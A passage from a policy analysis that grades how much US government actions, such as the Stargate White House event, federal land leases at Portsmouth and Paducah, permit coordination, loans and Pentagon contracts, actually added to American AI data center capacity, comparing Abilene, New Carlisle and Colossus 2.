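The true share is probably much lower, because other companies were already developing several of these sites before they became part of Stargate. Deceleration's *Open AI, Oracle to Power Massive $165B ‘Project Jupiter’ Data Center Campus* reports that the developer BorderPlex first proposed the New Mexico campus. Vantage announced the Shackelford campus in August 2025, five weeks before OpenAI named it as a Stargate site. Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which prepares powered sites for data centers, supplied the land in Port Washington, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Oracle announce Stargate data center site in Wisconsin*. These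 three sites account for 5.5 GW of the planned capacity.

This doesn't prove that the developers would have built the sites without Stargate. They may have been in private talks with Oracle or OpenAI from the start, or may have planned larger campuses because they had heard how much capacity OpenAI wanted. In February 2025, weeks after the Stargate announcement, Vantage agreed a deal for more than 1 GW of gas generation across its North American sites. A deal that large was probably under negotiation before the announcement, but Vantage chose Shackelford County for it later.

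The property tax abatement in Michigan came too late to explain the start of work. Developers began clearing land in Saline Township in December 2025, and the township board approved the abatement seven months later. Braddock (2026), in *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*, gave the project's cost as more than $43 billion. The abatement was worth $147 million a year, according to Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*. Over 12 years, at a 6% discount rate, its present value is about $1.2 billion, or 3% of the project's cost.

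Lee (2026) reported in *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* that the board then limited the abatement to the project's original cost of $4.8 billion. If the saving shrinks in proportion, it falls to about $16 million a year. If construction continues at the same pace, the developers did not need the other $131 million a year to finish the campus. That would not show whether they needed to expect the money when they started, because by July they had already spent too much to walk away easily.

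In April 2025, before construction began, New Mexico exempted microgrids, which are power systems that serve a single site, from its renewable energy requirements until 2035. Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* explains that this lets the campus run entirely on natural gas. The developers would otherwise have needed a different power plan, so the exemption is more likely than the White House event to have made the project possible on its current schedule. But its timing doesn't prove that it did, because legislators sometimes write an exemption because a developer has already chosen a site, as Virginia's did in 2008. The developers also replaced their planned turbines with fuel cells after the state refused a route for the gas pipeline, so they had more than one way to power the site.

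Texas can make a similar claim about the Shackelford County site only if it approves the gas plant there unusually quickly. VoltaGrid has applied to TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator, for an initial air permit for the plant, which would power the campus, according to the agency's public notice. The application shows that the project needs a permit, but not that the state gave it special help.

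### What the White House event could have added

A government can bring companies together with little effort, and the effects are hard to see. By hosting the partners, the White House could have reassured investors, helped OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank agree on a common plan, or encouraged state and local officials to move faster. At the event, President Trump promised to support the project with "unprecedented speed and urgency".

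Contracts were slow to follow the event, which suggests that it did not coordinate the partners. In March 2025, Oracle's Larry Ellison admitted that he had not yet signed any, according to Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. More than half a year after the event, the joint venture apparently still had no contracts for new buildings and hoped to build one small data center by the end of the year. Oracle and OpenAI were expanding without SoftBank, although they called the resulting sites Stargate sites.

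Oracle and OpenAI agreed on another 4.5 GW in July, and OpenAI named five more sites in September, as Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* reported. The timing is some evidence that convening helped, because agreements for gigawatts of capacity take months to negotiate. But the July agreement was between two companies that were already working together at Abilene. SoftBank is due to own the hardware only at Milam County and Lordstown, which account for at most 1.5 GW of the 9.6 GW planned.

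SoftBank's role has since grown. *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that SoftBank and OpenAI each put $500 million into SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building the Milam County campus, in January 2026. OpenAI signed 15-year leases on both Milam buildings that month, according to the data center directory Baxtel. Both steps came more than three months after land clearing and a year after the White House event. In August, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a lease for a campus larger than the seven earlier sites combined. If SB Energy builds it, the partnership between OpenAI and SoftBank will account for far more compute than it does now, but it would still be hard to credit the White House with a lease signed 19 months after the event.

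The evidence on investor confidence is thinner. The partners said in January 2025 that they would deploy $100 billion "immediately". Epoch AI estimates that the equipment and buildings running at Abilene almost two years later had cost about $31 billion. Spending on the unfinished sites would raise the total, but "immediately" was an exaggeration. A better test would be whether lenders offered the partners cheaper or larger loans after the event. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would have to separate the effect of the event from that of rising demand for AI. Meta, for instance, was not a Stargate partner but was reportedly speeding up its own gigawatt-scale plans in the same months.

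The best evidence is against a large effect on state and local officials. Texas approved the Abilene gas permit before the event, probably about five months earlier. In Doña Ana County, El Chuqueño found that the promoters did not mention OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank or the president at their public meetings before the tax vote. Stargate's prestige therefore can't have won over the public there, though commissioners may have known more in private.

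Convening probably added very little to the capacity running in December 2026, because Crusoe had already planned all of it. Convening could have a larger effect on capacity due in 2028, but the slow start and the developers' earlier work at several sites suggest that it still accounts for a small part of the total.

### When the sponsor changes

The White House event promoted particular companies, so its effect depends partly on whether others would have built in their place. This was tested in March 2026, when OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW and decided to put the extra 900 MW elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjoining 900 MW site with Crusoe.

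The planned capacity did not depend on OpenAI, so it did not depend on an event that brought OpenAI and its partners together. Crusoe already had land, construction crews and experience at the site, and Microsoft had complained only months earlier about a lack of buildings ready for its chips. This suggests that it would have been easier to find another customer than another usable site.

This evidence has limits. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest cloud provider, so OpenAI may use some of the capacity. Microsoft might also have built the same amount somewhere else, in which case its arrival at Abilene saved the site without adding to the national total. The expansion is also not yet certain, since Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists about 1.4 GW of further gas turbines at the campus as still in pre-construction.

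In August 2024, Crusoe submitted tax abatement documents for a second project, in Armstrong County, Texas, with the original Stargate building designs, according to Cleanview. Construction started in May 2025, and Google announced in November that it was building a data center there. Google may have agreed to this long before the announcement, but Crusoe had again prepared a site that suited more than one large customer.

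When a client pulls back from a site, however, another doesn't always take its place. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in June 2026 Crusoe paused construction of a 1.8 GW campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, at its unnamed client's request. Unlike OpenAI, which made room for another client when it left Abilene, a client that pauses a project may keep its rights to the site and so prevent anyone else from taking over.

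Three projects from one developer are too few to estimate a replacement rate. They suggest that, while demand is this strong, bringing together a particular set of sponsors adds less compute than making a site usable. If demand fell, customers would be harder to replace, and bringing sponsors together could matter more.

### Investment totals credited to the administration

The White House has published lists of private investment that it credits to the administration, and Stargate's $500 billion is one of the largest entries. An audit of such a list would apply the timeline test to every entry by finding when the company first committed to each part of the investment and subtracting the parts committed before the administration could have influenced them.

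Abilene is the part of Stargate that was clearly planned earlier. It has an eighth of the planned capacity at the seven sites, but its cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $31 billion, is only 6% of the announced $500 billion. The shares differ because the seven sites together cost much less than $500 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for six of them add up to about $255 billion, and the seventh, Lordstown, is small. When the White House counted the full $500 billion, roughly half of it therefore had no identifiable site, even among those that OpenAI named later. The 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 could account for the rest.

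The 6% can't represent the whole list, because companies may have announced some of the other investments entirely before the administration took office and others entirely after. The remaining 94% doesn't measure the administration's effect either, because it includes sites that private developers proposed and money that OpenAI would probably have spent anyway.

Dollar totals are also a poor measure of compute. The estimated cost of the Saline Township campus rose from $4.8 billion to more than $43 billion. Bisnow gives $165 billion for the New Mexico campus, while Epoch AI estimates $66 billion for the buildings and first set of chips. The larger figure may include decades of replacement chips. An audit that counted only gigawatts with a named site, a power source and a construction date would avoid most of these problems. It would count about 9.6 GW planned and 1.2 GW running for Stargate.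 All of the running capacity is at a campus that Crusoe announced six months before the White House event.

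## Records of federal land, permit, loan and purchase deals

Leases, permit applications, loans and purchase contracts leave dated records, so their effects are easier to trace than those of a White House event. The records show what the government gave and how much capacity followed, and they often give some indication of what the developer could have done without the government's help. As of December 2026, no AI campus planned for federal land offered since 2025 is known to have running chips, so any compute added by these land deals is due in 2027 or later.

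### Portsmouth

The largest deal is in Pike County, Ohio, where the Energy Department owns a former uranium enrichment plant called the Portsmouth site. In March 2026 the department announced a 10 GW data center campus there with SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that is also building Stargate's Milam County campus. In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of the Portsmouth campus for 20 years (Forster 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*).

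According to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026), the government leases land to an affiliate of SB Energy, and Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas plants under a trade agreement with the United States. SB Energy promises to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission equipment and for a faster cleanup of the site.

Federal land makes up a small part of SB Energy's Portsmouth campus. The Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026), an environmental notice from April, gives the leased area as about 189 acres. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for help with permits, puts the data centers on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. If the 17 planned buildings were spread evenly across all this land, the federal part would hold about 0.5 GW, or roughly one building. In *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, Salley (2026) found that SB Energy's stock market filing also puts most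 of the buildings off federal land. The lease has several phases, so the federal share could grow.

SB Energy had options to buy private plots by August, so it could probably have built most of the campus without the lease. The area's power lines are more valuable than the land. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SB Energy attributes the lines' spare capacity partly to the enrichment plant's closure. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW, due in 2028, to run mainly on the existing grid. The closure freed that capacity long before anyone proposed a data center, and SB Energy could probably have applied to use it for a campus on the private land alone.

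The timeline test leaves room for a federal role in the Pike County campus, though it ruled one out for the start of work at Abilene. The Department of Energy's *CX-270875* (2025) proposed the 189-acre lease in November 2025, and SB Energy unveiled its 9.2 GW gas plant three months later, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). Federal officials may therefore have brought the company to Pike County. That would make the campus additional for Ohio, but additional for the country only if SB Energy and OpenAI would not otherwise have built as much elsewhere. SB Energy reports a 19 GW pipeline of data center projects, so it had other places to build.

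The campus has no running capacity. Officials and executives held a groundbreaking ceremony on 20 March, according to the Department of Energy, but satellite images from late October and early November show only cleared land near the first two buildings, with no foundations. Quartr's summary of SB Energy's filing lists the full 8 GW as contracted but not under construction. Using the ceremony as the start date for construction would therefore be at least seven months too early.

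Pike County (2026) has also proposed exempting each building from property tax for 15 years, in return for payments that would total $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings. If the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the county each claimed credit for the whole campus, they would count the same 8 GW three times.

### Paducah and the other federal sites

The second large campus is at another former enrichment plant, in Paducah, Kentucky. In July, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named the investment firm Brookfield as the data center's developer. NextEra, a power company, is to build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The partners put the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private.

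The department describes a 1.8 GW campus, but *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported about 1.2 GW of computing capacity. The department's announcement gives a completion date of 2031, and Tamborrino gives 2032. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the electricity contract.

The price of the land is very unlikely to have decided this investment. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 6*, the department had tentatively identified 785 acres for lease. At the average price of data center land in the Carnegie Endowment's model, those acres would cost about $190 million, or 0.2% of the investment. The department also offers existing transmission capacity, water and fibre, which could save years compared with building on an undeveloped site. But Brookfield already invests in data centers elsewhere, so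 without Paducah it might have put the money into another site.

Other sites are further behind. The table shows the latest reported status of each.

| Site | Developer | Lease | Construction | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 189 acres leased by April 2026 | Land cleared | First 0.8 GW in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield and NextEra | Unsigned in August 2026 | None reported | Complete in 2031 or 2032 |
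| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | In negotiation, July 2026 | None reported | No date |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | None |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Choice due December 2025, outcome unclear | Unclear | None reported | No date |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | In negotiation from March 2026 | None reported | Fiscal year 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | In negotiation from March 2026 | None reported | Fiscal year 2029 |
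| Nine Army bases | Proposals due January 2027 | None | None | None |

The amount of land offered is a poor guide to how much compute will be built. Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers* gives 44,000 acres for the Idaho site, over 200 times the area leased at Portsmouth. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) gives 3,103 acres for Savannah River. The engineering company Amentum won only the right to negotiate a phased lease there, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *Potential 2 GW Gas-Fired Project Planned for SC Savannah River Site* (2026) reported that Amentum plans a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site power.

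Oak Ridge could provide evidence about what developers do without federal land. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Department of Energy received proposals for two plots there but turned them down for now. A spokesman's only explanation was that the department wanted to concentrate on signing leases in Ohio and Kentucky. If that was the real reason, the rejections did not reflect the quality of the bids, and researchers could track what the bidders build instead. If the bidders opened the same capacity elsewhere by the same date, that would show that the land added little.

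Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reported that the Army invited proposals in November for 25-year land leases at nine bases. The Army prefers projects that combine a power plant with a data center and will consider a power plant alone, but it will reject a data center alone. This condition reduces the risk that new data centers take power from existing customers, but it also means that developers must find their own turbines.

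The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management can readily lease much of the best land for geothermal power in the western United States. In its example, three wells together produce 10 MW, so a 5 GW data center campus would need 1,500 wells. The oil and gas industry drills far more wells than that, but at the time nobody had demonstrated geothermal power on this scale.

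Federal land could be most useful where local governments refuse to allow data centers. A newspaper report quoted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) says that one of the administration's aims is to overcome local opposition. At Portsmouth, however, most of the campus is on private land and SB Energy is negotiating with the county over taxes, so the federal lease has not let it avoid local government.

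### Federal permits

A data center on private land needs no general federal license. Local governments control zoning, and states issue most air permits, as Texas did at Abilene. Federal review begins only when a project needs something from a federal agency, such as land, money or permission to fill wetlands.

SB Energy expected to need an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers for its private land at Portsmouth, and applied for one on 27 May 2026. The project also needed a review of its effect on protected bats. The company did not want permitting help from the Energy Department at that time, so the department's approval of the lease did not resolve permitting for most of the campus.

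Presidents Biden and Trump both issued orders to speed up data center construction. Biden's, in January 2025, opened federal land to AI data centers but required clean energy. Trump replaced it that July with Executive Order 14318, which covers data centers that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 MW of demand, among others. It directs agencies to exempt more decisions from full environmental review, and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost doesn't trigger one. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) cites the order in offering land at Oak Ridge.

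The Energy Department used one of these shorter routes for the Portsmouth lease, a categorical exclusion, which exempts types of decision that normally have little environmental effect. At most 163 days passed between the notice proposing the lease and the notice describing the land as leased. That is quick for a federal land deal, but a developer using only private land would not have needed the lease.

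In June 2026, Portsmouth became the first computing project to join FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates permits for large projects. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) explains that projects in the programme get a full permitting timetable, which agencies manage on a public website. To qualify by the route SB Energy used, a project must face a full environmental review and cost more than $200 million. Many data centers on private land don't face such a review, so they would not qualify by this route.

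No one has published a measurement of how much time the order or FAST-41 has saved on a data center. SB Energy planned to start construction in October, and the satellite images suggest that it was roughly on schedule. This is weak evidence that the programme saved time, because nobody knows how long the Corps would have taken without it.

Even if the time saved on the permit were measured, it would add compute only if the permit were the last obstacle, and at Portsmouth the slower approvals seem to involve power. Ohio's power siting board had scheduled hearings on a 1.77 GW gas plant for December and January. By mid-November, the developer of a second, 5 GW plant had not formally applied, and no one had applied to build the gas pipeline. An interstate pipeline needs federal approval, so federal officials could still speed up that step once a company applies.

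### The case for special compute zones

The Institute for Progress proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would speed up permits and help pay for new power plants so that companies could build campuses of at least 5 GW. The zones could be on federal land or near nuclear plants, retiring coal plants or geothermal resources. In return, companies would have to protect their AI models against theft by foreign governments.

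The think tank calls round-the-clock generation the greatest bottleneck for multi-gigawatt campuses and says that a new transmission line takes ten years on average. It argues that technology companies can afford expensive electricity, because electricity makes up only about 5% of the cost of running AI chips, but can't easily remove the uncertainty over permits and new technology. Investors either demand a higher return for bearing that uncertainty or stay away.

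Developers who get access to federal land still need permits to build on it. The Institute for Progress criticized the Biden order for opening land without dealing with those permits. It wants new exemptions from environmental review and use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to fill some orders before others. These measures would be particularly useful if a data center campus had its funding, customers and equipment but was waiting for a federal decision.

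The same proposal reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. A priority order could get turbines to a compute zone sooner, but unless factories make more of them, another buyer will get its turbines later. If that buyer is an American data center, the order only shifts capacity from one American site to another. The think tank has a stronger case for projects that would otherwise go to the Gulf states, because moving them to the United States would raise American capacity even if the world total stayed the same.

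Portsmouth resembles such a zone, with 10 GW planned, coordinated permits and government-arranged money for power. Its progress so far doesn't show that building in a zone is faster. Stargate's Abilene campus, which uses no federal land, started running 16 months after land clearing began. Portsmouth's first phase is due about two years after its land clearing. The comparison is rough because Portsmouth's first phase is much larger than Abilene's first building.

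The security conditions also depend on additionality, because a company that can build almost as fast outside the zone can refuse them.

### Loans for power

The clearest federal loan to check is for Crane, a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor and that Microsoft would buy all its output for 20 years. The Institute for Progress says the price was above the market rate. In November 2025, 14 months after Constellation's announcement, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan for the restart.

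The loan therefore did not cause Constellation to restart the reactor, and it doesn't explain the faster schedule. In June 2025 Constellation moved the expected restart from 2028 to 2027 because the regional grid operator had agreed to connect the plant early.

The loan covers more than 60% of the $1.6 billion that Constellation said the restart would cost. If the government charged two percentage points less interest than private lenders, Constellation would initially save $20 million a year. The 835 MW reactor should produce about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so the saving is about $3 per megawatt-hour. That is useful to Constellation but unlikely to determine whether a project with a 20-year contract at a premium price goes ahead.

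In October 2025 the department also guaranteed $1.6 billion in borrowing for the utility AEP to upgrade about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. AEP expected the guarantee to save its customers $275 million in financing costs. A regulated utility can usually borrow for such work and recover the cost from its customers, so the guarantee seems more likely to lower the cost of the upgrades than to add transmission capacity. It could still add capacity if state regulators would have rejected some upgrades at the higher cost.

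When private lenders can't judge a project's risk, federal money is more likely to fund something that wouldn't otherwise be built. The Institute for Progress gives the example of NuScale, which planned a small nuclear plant for a group of Utah utilities. The utilities first agreed to buy 26% of its output at $59 per megawatt-hour. After costs rose, NuScale asked them to buy 80% at $89, and the project collapsed. A federal loan might have saved it, but new types of nuclear plant are unlikely to power many data centers this decade.

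The $33.3 billion promised for the gas plants at Portsmouth is nearly twice the $17 billion that SB Energy says it has raised from lenders for all its projects. The company also lost $3.2 billion on $139 million of sales in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. SB Energy would probably struggle to borrow $33.3 billion alone, though SoftBank might help.

The money has so far only been promised. A company jointly owned by the Commerce Department and a Japanese state lender's affiliate is supposed to own the plants, but SB Energy says in its filing that it has no agreement, binding or non-binding, with any government body on funding or building them. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to give up some reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy says it still has access to the turbines it needs. If the money and turbines arrive, the deal could add power in Ohio.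 The national gain would be smaller if those turbines would otherwise have powered other American data centers.

Keeping old plants open provides power without new turbines, which are in short supply. The Institute for Progress counted 74 American coal plants, with 35 GW of capacity, due to retire by the end of 2029. In *AI First* (2026), Yau, Haugen and colleagues at the Climate and Community Institute, a progressive think tank, criticize the government for the cost and pollution caused by its demands that fossil fuel plants stay open. The share of compute attributable to these demands depends on how many owners would have delayed retirement anyway as demand for electricity rose.

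Yau and colleagues attribute the AI buildout to political decisions, which gives the government much more credit than the individual deals support. They calculate that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion of federal tax in 2025, enough to pay for about 1.7 GW of data centers if the companies spent it all on them. But they also write that there seem to be endless ways to finance AI and that electricity is becoming the main obstacle. If so, much of the tax savings paid for data centers that the companies would have built anyway.

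### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar proposed a federal backstop and then withdrew the proposal. The next day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers.

Sacks also argued that the country had at least five leading AI developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. If those rivals would use the failed developer's chips and sites, rescuing it would add little compute. Microsoft's takeover of the Abilene expansion fits this argument, but it happened while demand was strong. If lenders lost confidence in the whole industry, the rivals would be short of money too.

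In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to offer grants, loans or guarantees to manufacturers of equipment such as electrical transformers. Helping transformer factories is more likely to add compute than guaranteeing OpenAI's debt, because it could expand the supply of a scarce input, though that would take years.

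OpenAI's capacity kept growing without a backstop. Most of the Abilene campus started running in the year after the dispute, but construction of at least some of those buildings had begun months before it, so their opening doesn't show whether OpenAI could finance new ones.

The Portsmouth lease is a better test, because OpenAI signed it nine months after the dispute. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) says that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and has an option to extend its support to the other 3.75 GW. The guarantee shrinks over 20 years and pays out only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments.

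A federal guarantee for the first 4.25 GW would probably have replaced Nvidia's rather than added compute. It might have changed the deal's terms, because Nvidia also became the campus's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment and bought a stake in SB Energy. The remaining 3.75 GW will be more informative, because a public guarantee could add compute there if Nvidia doesn't use its option and lenders then refuse to fund the buildings. As of December 2026, neither part has a finished building, so private guarantees have produced a contract at Portsmouth but no compute.

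### Government purchases of computing and power

The Army's projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway come closest to a federal commitment to buy computing before a data center exists. 李's *以土地换算力*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the Army would provide land and receive computing capacity in return. The private equity firm Carlyle would develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and the data center company CyrusOne 1,201 acres at Dugway. Each company would pay about $2 billion for its project.

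At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, $2 billion would pay for only about 70 MW. If the money covers buildings but not chips, it might pay for around 190 MW, judging by the debt on Anthropic's sites. The two projects together would then have 2% to 5% of the capacity OpenAI has leased at Portsmouth, and the Army would receive only part of the projects' capacity.

The Army's share could still be additional, because some military data can't go to an ordinary commercial data center and a secure building on a base may be the only suitable place for it. The claim is weaker for the capacity that the developers rent to private customers, whom they could serve from elsewhere. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that an Army call for ideas, which also concerned manufacturing, drew 200 proposals. Proposals take little effort to write, so that number doesn't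 show how many developers would build.

Most federal spending on computing goes to services that companies already sell. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared since December 2022, has a ceiling of $9 billion through mid-2028. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a 1 GW site, the full $9 billion would pay for an average of just under 0.2 GW over that period. This is about 1% of American AI capacity, and the true share is lower because much of the contract is unrelated to AI. SB Energy's backlog is $430 billion, almost 50 times the contract's ceiling.

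The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers are smaller. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. Even if the companies spent the full $800 million on computing, the money would pay for less than 0.1 GW of computing capacity for one year.

Federal purchases of power are separate and also small. In January 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for federal agencies, signed a ten-year, $840 million electricity contract with Constellation. Even at $50 per megawatt-hour, Microsoft would pay about four times as much each year for Crane's output. The contract supplies government buildings, so it helps AI data centers only if it leads Constellation to generate more power than it otherwise would.

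Private companies already make the kind of energy commitments that governments might offer. According to the Institute for Progress, Meta had contracts for more than 1.2 GW of solar and storage by December 2024, and Amazon invested $500 million in the nuclear company X-energy. A federal promise to buy power would matter more for a project that even these companies consider too risky.

### Grading the deals

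The grades below rate each deal's claim to have added to American compute as of the project's due date. For a strong claim, the government must have acted before the developer committed to the project, and must have removed an obstacle that nobody else could have removed. A claim is partial if the help could have removed a real obstacle but the developer had another way around it, or if the help is not yet certain. A claim is weak if the developer's decision came before the help or a private substitute was available. None of the deals has a strong claim so far.

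| Deal | Capacity and date | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth land lease | Room for about 0.5 GW, from 2028 | Weak | Most of the campus is on private land |
| Portsmouth permit coordination | First 0.8 GW in 2028 | Weak | No measured time saving, and power may take longer |
| Portsmouth gas plant funding | 9.2 GW of generation, no firm date | Partial | SB Energy would struggle to borrow this much alone, but nobody has signed a funding agreement |
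| Paducah land | 1.2 GW of computing by 2031 or 2032 | Partial | The site has useful infrastructure, but Brookfield could invest elsewhere |
| Savannah River land | 1 GW, no date | Weak | No lease reported |
| Fort Bliss and Dugway land for computing | Perhaps 0.14 to 0.38 GW in total, fiscal years 2027 and 2029 | Partial | The Army may need secure computing on a base, but private customers could go elsewhere |
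| Crane loan | 835 MW of electricity, 2027 | Weak | Microsoft signed its contract 14 months earlier |
| AEP transmission guarantee | Upgrades to about 5,000 miles of lines | Weak | The utility could probably have borrowed at a higher rate |
| Pentagon cloud and AI contracts | Under 0.3 GW, through mid-2028 | Weak | The companies already sold these services to private customers |

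## Comparing sites and countries with more and less government help

A lease or loan contract records what help a government gave a project, but not how fast the project would have gone without it. Researchers can estimate that with a matched comparison. They find projects of similar size, start date and developer that received different amounts of help, and attribute the difference in speed to the help. This works only if the projects don't differ in anything else that affects speed. Gigawatt campuses rarely meet that condition, because only a handful exist and each has its own design, power source and chips.

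### Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2

The obvious site to compare with Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, is the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Land clearing there began less than four months before it did in Abilene. Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) began work on Colossus 2 in Memphis nine months after work began in Abilene.

Most of the table's figures come from Epoch AI's history of Abilene and its similar pages *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Colossus 2*. The dates for 1 GW of facility power are estimates based on IT power plus a normal allowance for cooling and other overheads. The cumulative computing row shows each site's capacity multiplied by the time it has been running.

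| | Abilene | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | May 2024 | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| First power | September 2025 (103 MW of IT power) | June 2025 (398 MW) | October 2025 (239 MW) |
| Months from land clearing to first power | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 GW of facility power | November 2026 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Months from land clearing to 1 GW | 29 | 25 | 16 |
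| IT power, late November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,037 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Cumulative computing to 1 December 2026 | 0.48 million H100e-years | 0.76 million | 0.76 million |
| Main power source | Grid and on-site gas | Grid | Gas turbines nearby |
| Estimated cost per GW of IT power | $38 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion |
| Notable help | White House support; gas permit in six days | Large grid connection from the utility | Turbines allowed to run for a year without a permit |

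Abilene had the president's public backing and a very fast gas permit, yet it took four months longer than New Carlisle to reach 1 GW. Other differences between the projects explain the delay better than the government help does. Abilene's developer, Crusoe, had never built a large data center before. Amazon cools New Carlisle with outside air, so it had less cooling equipment to install. Abilene also had technical trouble and went offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to Cleanview's newsletter.

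New Carlisle also had help. Its utility connected a gigawatt in about two years, while connections in Northern Virginia were taking up to seven years and Ohio's largest utility had stopped accepting requests. That connection may have been worth more to Amazon than anything the White House did for Stargate. Tax relief probably explains little of the gap in speed, because a tax break doesn't speed up construction.

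The identical costs per gigawatt suggest that Epoch AI applied a standard cost model to all three sites, so these figures can't show which power source is cheaper. Cleanview reports that a building with power and cooling but no chips typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive put the company's own cost at $19.2 billion, including gas plants. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, the extra $8 billion to $10 billion is about what a developer would lose from a delay of a year and a half, so on-site power is worth its cost only if it saves roughly that much time.

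### How far ahead New Carlisle was

Cleanview reported that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026 with five times as much capacity as Abilene, which would put Abilene at about 0.2 GW. A month later, Epoch AI estimated Abilene at 0.6 GW. Most of the difference came from Buildings 3 and 4, which Epoch AI at first counted as running. They looked complete in a satellite image from 24 March, but Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which matches the capacity of the first two buildings alone.

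Epoch AI's 0.6 GW was facility power, whereas Oracle's 200 MW was IT power, which probably explains the rest of the difference. The factor of five may also compare New Carlisle's facility power with Abilene's IT power. Epoch AI's revised figures for IT power alone are 910 MW for New Carlisle and 206 MW for Abilene, a factor of 4.4.

New Carlisle's lead in computing capacity was only 2.7 times, because Abilene's Nvidia chips do more computing per watt than New Carlisle's Amazon chips. Abilene moved ahead on this measure in September. Other trackers disagree more widely. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. A study of government help could therefore reach different conclusions about the same sites depending on whose data it used.

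### A permit exemption in Mississippi

Colossus 2 has the clearest link between a government's decision and a site's speed. In May 2026 it had no power from the local utility, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. All of its electricity came from about 59 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW at an old power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought the plant, six miles from the data center, as opposition to new gas generation grew around Memphis. Mississippi's regulator treats turbines on trailers as mobile and lets them run for up to a year without a permit.

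The same regulator approved a permit for 41 permanent generators in March 2026. If xAI had had to wait until then to run any turbines, its first 239 MW would have started about five months later, a loss of 0.1 GW-years. If everything built afterwards had also been delayed by five months, the loss by late November 2026 would have been about 0.4 GW-years. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 0.04 GW-years that the fast gas permit might have added at Abilene.

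Both figures depend on the assumption that xAI would have obeyed a stricter rule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that xAI ran turbines at its first Memphis site before it had formal air permits, and it might have done so again. It could also have applied for the Southaven permit earlier. But xAI could not have quickly switched to grid power, because in May 2025 the Memphis utility was still studying how much power it could supply.

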